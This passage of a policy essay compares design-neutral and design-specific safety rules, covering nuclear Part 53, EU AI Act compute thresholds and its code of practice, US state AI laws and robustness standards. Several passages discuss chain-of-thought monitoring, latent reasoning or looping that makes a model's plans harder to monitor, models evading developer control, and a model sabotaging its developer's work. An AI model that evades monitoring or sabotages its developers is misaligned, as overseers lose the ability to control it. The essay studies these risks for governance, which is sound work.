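The same test results can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on what engineers know about the system's internals. This is a practical version of Santos-Grueiro's point that tests alone can't rule out different behaviour outside the tests. But the 95% is a judgement, and if it is too optimistic, anything calculated from it will be too. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to justify such a figure.

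This is why they recommend putting guards around such networks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say that engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties it needs. They want governments to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses. Such a rule would govern the system's architecture without specifying the network's design. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some monitors will themselves need AI, for instance to detect the road, which raises the problem that Fenn and colleagues describe again.

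The argument is strongest where harm must be extremely rare. A developer could run enough automated tests to check a looser limit, such as one leak per million messages.

### A reactor rule for any technology

American reactor regulations were developed around large plants cooled by ordinary water. Developers of other designs have had to seek exemptions from, or reinterpretations of, rules written for equipment their plants may not have. *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, compares this to requiring every vehicle to have four wheels, which excludes motorcycles. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write an alternative that would fit any technology. The NRC (2026) issued the final version, also called Part 53, in March after reviewing 915 comments on its proposal.

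The rule took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain open, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Part 53 starts with a goal that applies to every reactor and works down to the equipment in one plant. The first three steps below follow the text reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), and the last two come from eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026):

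1. The primary safety function is to limit the release of radioactive material.
2. For *design-basis accidents*, the imagined accidents against which engineers design a plant, the rule sets a number. A person who spent any two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area after the release began must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation.
3. The applicant identifies the other safety functions that this particular plant needs, such as removing heat or controlling chemical reactions.
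4. The applicant sets criteria for each design feature that performs those functions.
5. Analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or some combination must show that each feature meets its criteria.

Design-specific evidence is therefore needed again from step 3 onward. For example, a reactor cooled with liquid sodium has to keep the sodium away from air and water, which isn't a concern for one cooled with helium.

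Even the 25-rem limit, which is exact and mentions no technology, can't be checked from outside, because that would require causing an accident and measuring the dose at the fence. Regulators describe the figure as a reference value for evaluating designs, not as an acceptable dose. Engineers have to calculate the dose with computer models of the plant and show that those models are valid for the conditions in question.

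Part 53 also keeps one direct restriction on architecture. For accidents outside the design-basis group, the safety analysis may not rely on a single design feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". The definition of defence in depth, in the copy published by Lexaris, calls for at least two independent and redundant layers. The Breakthrough Institute objects that a reactor with strong inherent safety might have to add layers that barely change the risk. The rule's justification is that the layers compensate for uncertainty in the analysis, so there is some protection if the design-specific evidence is wrong.

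In October 2026, the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 so that applicants can use results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. But applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Part 53 has been in force for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether it makes approval faster or plants safer.

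### Who decides what is safe enough

In all three fields, the standards set goals that apply to any design, but rely on evidence that makes sense only for a specific design. The weakness is that someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a vague goal leaves most of the decision to that person.

Part 53 sets a clear goal for design-basis accidents, the 25-rem limit, and a vague one for other accidents. *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR, 2026) requires applicants to use risk measures that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, without giving a number. An earlier draft had one, but edits published by the NRC deleted it on the grounds that the agency's numerical safety goals were meant for nuclear power in general, not for individual plants.

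The Breakthrough Institute argues that this moves the burden from meeting a standard to defining one. Much will then depend on official guidance, how staff interpret the rule, and the first few decisions. The institute expects most applicants to be cautious and use established benchmarks, which would then become an unofficial standard. The runway study leaves a similar gap. It lists what engineers must show but not how to show it, so each applicant would have to work out a plan detailed enough to satisfy the regulator.

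The countries that use the Common Criteria dealt with this problem by making the lower levels more specific. Since 2014 they have recognised each other's certificates above a basic level only if the product follows a jointly written profile. Each profile comes with test instructions for one type of product, such as checking that a locked-out administrator can't log in even with the correct password. These instructions make results from different laboratories easier to compare without changing what buyers need. But people can write them only for types of product they already understand, so the first product of a new type has none.

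Assessors also have to do this work when the rules specify design in detail. Such rules make approval predictable for products like the ones the rule-makers had in mind. But when a developer submits a different kind of design, such as a reactor that doesn't use water, the assessor has to decide which rules still apply and what should replace the others, often without a stated goal to judge by.

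## What current AI laws and standards assume about architecture

The AI laws in force in late 2026 define which models they cover and require the developers of those models to assess risks, take precautions and report, but they rarely state what a safe model must do. Most of these duties would suit almost any design. The laws' assumptions about how developers build AI are mainly in their definitions of which models are covered.

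### The EU's claim to neutrality

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission said it wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". But the proposal counted software as AI only if its developer had used a technique from a list that included machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. Legislators later dropped the list, and the final text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

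The word "infers" still makes the Act's coverage depend on a system's design, because the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A bank that screens loan applicants with a trained network is therefore covered, while a bank that reaches the same decisions with simple hand-written rules may not be.

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the Act contains both architecture-neutral and architecture-relative requirements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which is neutral about design but vague. Article 10 regulates training data, but for systems that have none, its data quality rules apply only to the data used for testing. Stating which designs a rule applies to and what replaces it for the rest is a simple, honest way to write an architecture-relative rule.

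These duties don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. It describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

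### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model mostly by what it can do, which is to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It mentions training on large amounts of data, but only as an example. The definition is close to design-neutral, and for that reason a small company would have trouble deciding whether it applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that listing all the relevant capabilities isn't feasible, and offer a simpler test. A model probably counts if it meets two conditions:

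- its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication;
- it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

The figure is based on roughly how much computation developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, notes that the Commission had first proposed $10^{22}$. The Commission says it raised the number after removing some models from its reference examples because academic and other non-commercial researchers had trained them.

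The second condition is about outputs, but it also rests on the Commission's theory that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. A system that controlled robots or designed proteins would fail this condition however capable it was.

Neither condition is decisive, because the legal definition is based on capability and training compute is only an indicator of it. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both conditions but isn't general-purpose, since it can do only one task. A model that doesn't meet them still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do many different things. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and may change its approach as the technology evolves.

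A second threshold matters more for safety. If a general-purpose model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced models and could spread widely through society. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, test results and number of users.

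### Counting the computation

The guidelines give developers two ways to estimate training compute, and accept any method that is accurate to within about 30%. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips $N$, the time they ran $L$, their peak speed $H$ and the share of that speed they achieved $U$:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

Training compute can be estimated for any network by multiplying the chip-hours used by the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. The European Commission applies this method to an image diffusion model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about $10^{23}$ operations.

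The other method, which the guidelines call "architecture-based", counts the operations in one training pass and multiplies by the number of passes. For some large, dense transformers there is a shortcut:

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives $7.5 \times 10^{22}$, just under the first threshold.

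The shortcut is accurate only if the model uses each weight once per token. If the developer of that model had looped all its layers four times during training, the real total would have been about $3 \times 10^{23}$, well over the threshold, but $6PD$ would still give $7.5 \times 10^{22}$. For a mixture-of-experts model, the shortcut gives too high a total, because it counts all the weights when each token uses only some of them. The Commission limits the shortcut to dense transformers, and the full method of counting operations gives the right total in both cases. The threshold therefore works for new architectures, provided that developers check that the formula fits before using it.

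What counts as training is harder to settle. If a developer has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But if a large model serves as the teacher for a smaller one, a process called *distillation*, the compute used to train the teacher need not count, even though the smaller model's abilities come largely from the teacher. The rules for modified models also depend on compute. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A modification could remove the model's safety training with far less compute than that.

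### What reasoning did to the threshold

Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a period in which a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and the results set the limit of what AI could do. A regulator could identify the most capable models by counting the operations used to train them, before anyone had tested them.

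Reasoning models weakened the link, because they do better when they write more before answering. Take a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the $6PD$ formula its training took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so:

| How someone uses the model | Tokens generated | Computation for one question |
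|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 1,000 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP |
| 100 long attempts, keeping the best | 5 million | $10^{18}$ FLOP |

The second user uses 5,000 times as much computation on the question and may solve problems that the first user can't, but the total training computation is the same for both. A looped model would raise the same difficulty if its operator could add loops after training.

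Ansari finds that the EU threshold, a similar one in a since-revoked American executive order, and the emerging British approach all ignore computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only $10^{24}$ in one that reasons longer. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio surely varies by task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter. It reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

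Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first filter but can't regulate what happens after training. Ansari also assesses 20 ways to govern models in use, such as monitoring and access controls. Commercial technology exists for 15 of them, but Ansari finds none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. One of the 20 is monitoring the chain of thought, so regulating use instead of training can introduce a different assumption about architecture.

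Once a model is over the threshold, European law also covers how it is used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires evaluators to try to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting how much computation it uses, giving it tools or training it further. But a developer whose model reaches dangerous capabilities with little training compute may never have to run the tests that would reveal them, unless the Commission designates the model.

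### What developers must disclose

The code of practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the commitments on safety and security, which concern only models with systemic risk. A separate chapter on transparency, for all general-purpose models, includes a documentation form. Together they ask about architecture in four places:

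| Where | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Documentation form | "A general description of the model architecture, e.g. a transformer architecture", in a recommended 20 words |
| Model Report, description | "a high-level description of the model's architecture" and how it differs from the developer's other models |
| Model Report, changes in risk | For example, a summary of "novel architectures" that materially improve efficiency or capabilities |
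| Records for the EU's AI Office, on request | "a detailed description of the model's architecture" and of how it fits into larger systems |

The form's wording comes from the copy published by Dastra. Twenty words are enough to name a "transformer" or "mixture of experts", but hardly enough to explain how a model shares its cache between loops, and that sharing can greatly change the model's opaque serial depth. The detailed description could cover this if an official knew to ask for it. During the drafting, companies argued that details of their architecture were trade secrets.

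None of these items permits or forbids a design, and neither does the code's central safety rule. Developers must sort each risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, decide which tiers are acceptable, and go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. The code, written by Samwald and colleagues, also lets developers replace some listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives. But each developer sets and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions about models with the same capabilities.

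Under the code, developers are to give outside evaluators a model's chains of thought "if available". They should also tell the AI Office about anything that affects how well their precautions work, such as a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". This is firmer than the informal commitments at issue in the Astra dispute, but it only requires developers to report the change. A developer could switch to latent reasoning, disclose the switch and have no chain of thought to share.

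The code also covers parts of the system beyond the network. Under one of its recitals, developers should consider "the system architecture", other software and the computing resources available during use, because these affect whether safety measures work.

OpenAI has signed the code. If it followed these commitments when it released Astra in the EU, the AI Office has a description of the architecture and may know whether the model has loops. The public isn't entitled to that description. Developers must publish a summary of the report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets from it.

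### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The code lets developers do less work on a model that resembles one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company has shown that the largest is safe, it shouldn't have to start again for the smaller ones.

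The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". Usually this means that it has been through the full assessment, though models released before the code was published can also qualify. The developer needs enough information about it, including "relevant architectural details". The new model then has to pass three tests for each risk:

1. The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
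2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the two models, in architecture or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

A model that passes is exempt from several duties, including giving outside evaluators free access after release.

The third test requires a reason to expect the new model to behave like the old one outside the benchmarks, such as a shared architecture or similar training. Santos-Grueiro showed that benchmarks alone can't provide such a reason.

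Suppose a company has assessed an ordinary transformer and then builds a smaller, looped one that scores lower on everything. The new model easily passes the second test, but the third depends on whether the company thinks looping could foreseeably increase the risk of losing control of the model, for instance by making its plans harder to monitor. Researchers disagreed about this in September 2026. A company that attributes falling monitorability to general progress rather than looping would conclude that its new model is similarly safe, while its critics would say the model needs a full assessment.

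The company has to justify its conclusion to the AI Office, which can reject it. But the test covers only "known" differences and foreseeable effects, so it works least well for an architecture that nobody has studied. The code calls for a wide safety margin where developers lack information but doesn't specify its size.

### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" is one of the most design-neutral descriptions of danger in any AI law. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon, by evading its developer's control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight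 in a way that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. That last standard would make sense for a machine of any design.

However, SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses such a risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk. Developers choose their own thresholds, and in practice they choose ones that don't depend on architecture. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies. Every policy in the original version of the survey used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons.

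New York's legislature came closer to setting a safety property. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones, which closed part of the gap in the compute threshold. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 follows California's approach instead. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

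Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but because the law doesn't specify a safety property, they have little basis for finding the framework too weak.

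The duties are mostly neutral about architecture, but the laws still assume trained networks. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights if someone dies or is injured as a result. A hand-written program has no weights to steal, and its developer wouldn't reach the training threshold either. This assumption is harmless today because no such program comes close to the abilities that worry legislators.

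The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause the development of advanced AI. This kind of ban does specify a property that systems must not have, but the threshold is hard to set. Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems.

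Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban doesn't specify an architecture, but it needs a definition of "builds". A model that on its own designs and trains its successor clearly qualifies. A model that writes code for engineers who then train the successor may or may not qualify, depending on how the company organises its work and very little on the network's architecture.

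### Technical standards

Standards bodies have written both general and design-specific documents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a general standard, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects, keep records and improve its procedures. It can be this general because it regulates the organisation, not the AI system. A company could comply fully and still sell a dangerous model, as long as it followed a sound process in deciding to sell it.

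The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about neural networks only. It deals with robustness, and the second part (2023) covers formal methods, which give mathematical proofs and not just test results. A typical property requires that small changes to an input $x$ leave the system's answer $f(x)$ the same:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Nothing in this formula refers to a network. Proving it does involve the network, as a common method shows:

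1. The verifier replaces each input number with a range. Two pixels $a$ and $b$ might vary from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. It works out the range of each unit in the first layer. A unit that computes $2a - b$ and turns negative results into zero must produce something between 1.2 and 1.8.
3. It repeats this, layer by layer, up to the output.
4. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the ranges can alter the answer.

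The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the method can fail to prove a true property. The method works because a network consists of a few simple operations repeated many times. To prove the same formula for a decision tree, a verifier would follow the branches instead.

The formula also assumes that a "small" change to an input has a meaningful definition. Slightly brightening a pixel rarely changes what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that should alter the answer. The standard's property is therefore neutral about architecture but suits some tasks much better than others.

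Formal safety standards for the most advanced models are still at an early stage. AISI's October statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), says that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee these systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Developing best practice first lets people learn which methods work before they fix them in a standard. It also means that the first standards will probably reflect the architectures companies use now.

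The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is a research agenda rather than a policy document, but it separates the stages of the work much as Jackson and Zave did. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems covers specification and validation ("defining the system's purpose"), then design and implementation, and then verification, which checks whether the system works as specified. It lists all three as needing more research. One priority under specification and validation is to prevent and measure sycophancy, where a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs. Sycophancy is a fault in any adviser, human or machine, but it is hard to specify because agreeing with the user is often correct.

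A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Several concern the system architecture but don't depend on the network, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues say the principles vary in maturity. Some already have tools that work across different products, which makes shared standards easier, while methods for groups of interacting agents are still being researched.

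### Whether safety belongs to the model

Most of these laws regulate the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this approach in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into visiting a fake website. The text may read like an ordinary message from a bank or an employer, and the harmful part is the link, which the attacker can add later. The request doesn't show how the message will be used, so a model that refuses will also turn away honest users, and one that complies will sometimes help a criminal.

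Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers. They also want evaluators to assess how much a model adds to what criminals can already do. They accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context.

If they are right, a requirement on the model alone can't guarantee safety, whatever the architecture, just as we can't tell whether Leveson's valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the specification $S$ isn't enough without the environment assertions $E$.

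But $S$ still matters. The safety of aircraft and drugs also depends on how they are used. A drug that cures at one dose can kill at another, and terrorists have used sound aircraft as weapons. Governments nevertheless regulate both as products, by approving them for stated conditions and requiring that they be safe in ordinary use, and they deal with deliberate misuse through other laws. Product regulation is needed because measures against misuse, such as airport security, can't prevent an engine from failing in normal flight.

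The phishing example is also about misuse, in which a person supplies the bad intention. It is much less relevant to a model that sabotages its developer's work without being asked. The environment still matters there, since a model can't sabotage code it can't access, but users would reasonably want to know whether the model tends to do such things. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against rules that require a model to recognise every harmful request and weakest against rules on loss of control.

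The comparison with drugs fits general-purpose models poorly. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, and can weigh its benefits and harms for patients with those conditions. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so nobody can say what "ordinary use" covers. An email assistant or an airline booking system does have a definite job, and a regulator could approve the whole system for that job, including the model, its tools and the checks around them, much as it would approve a drug.
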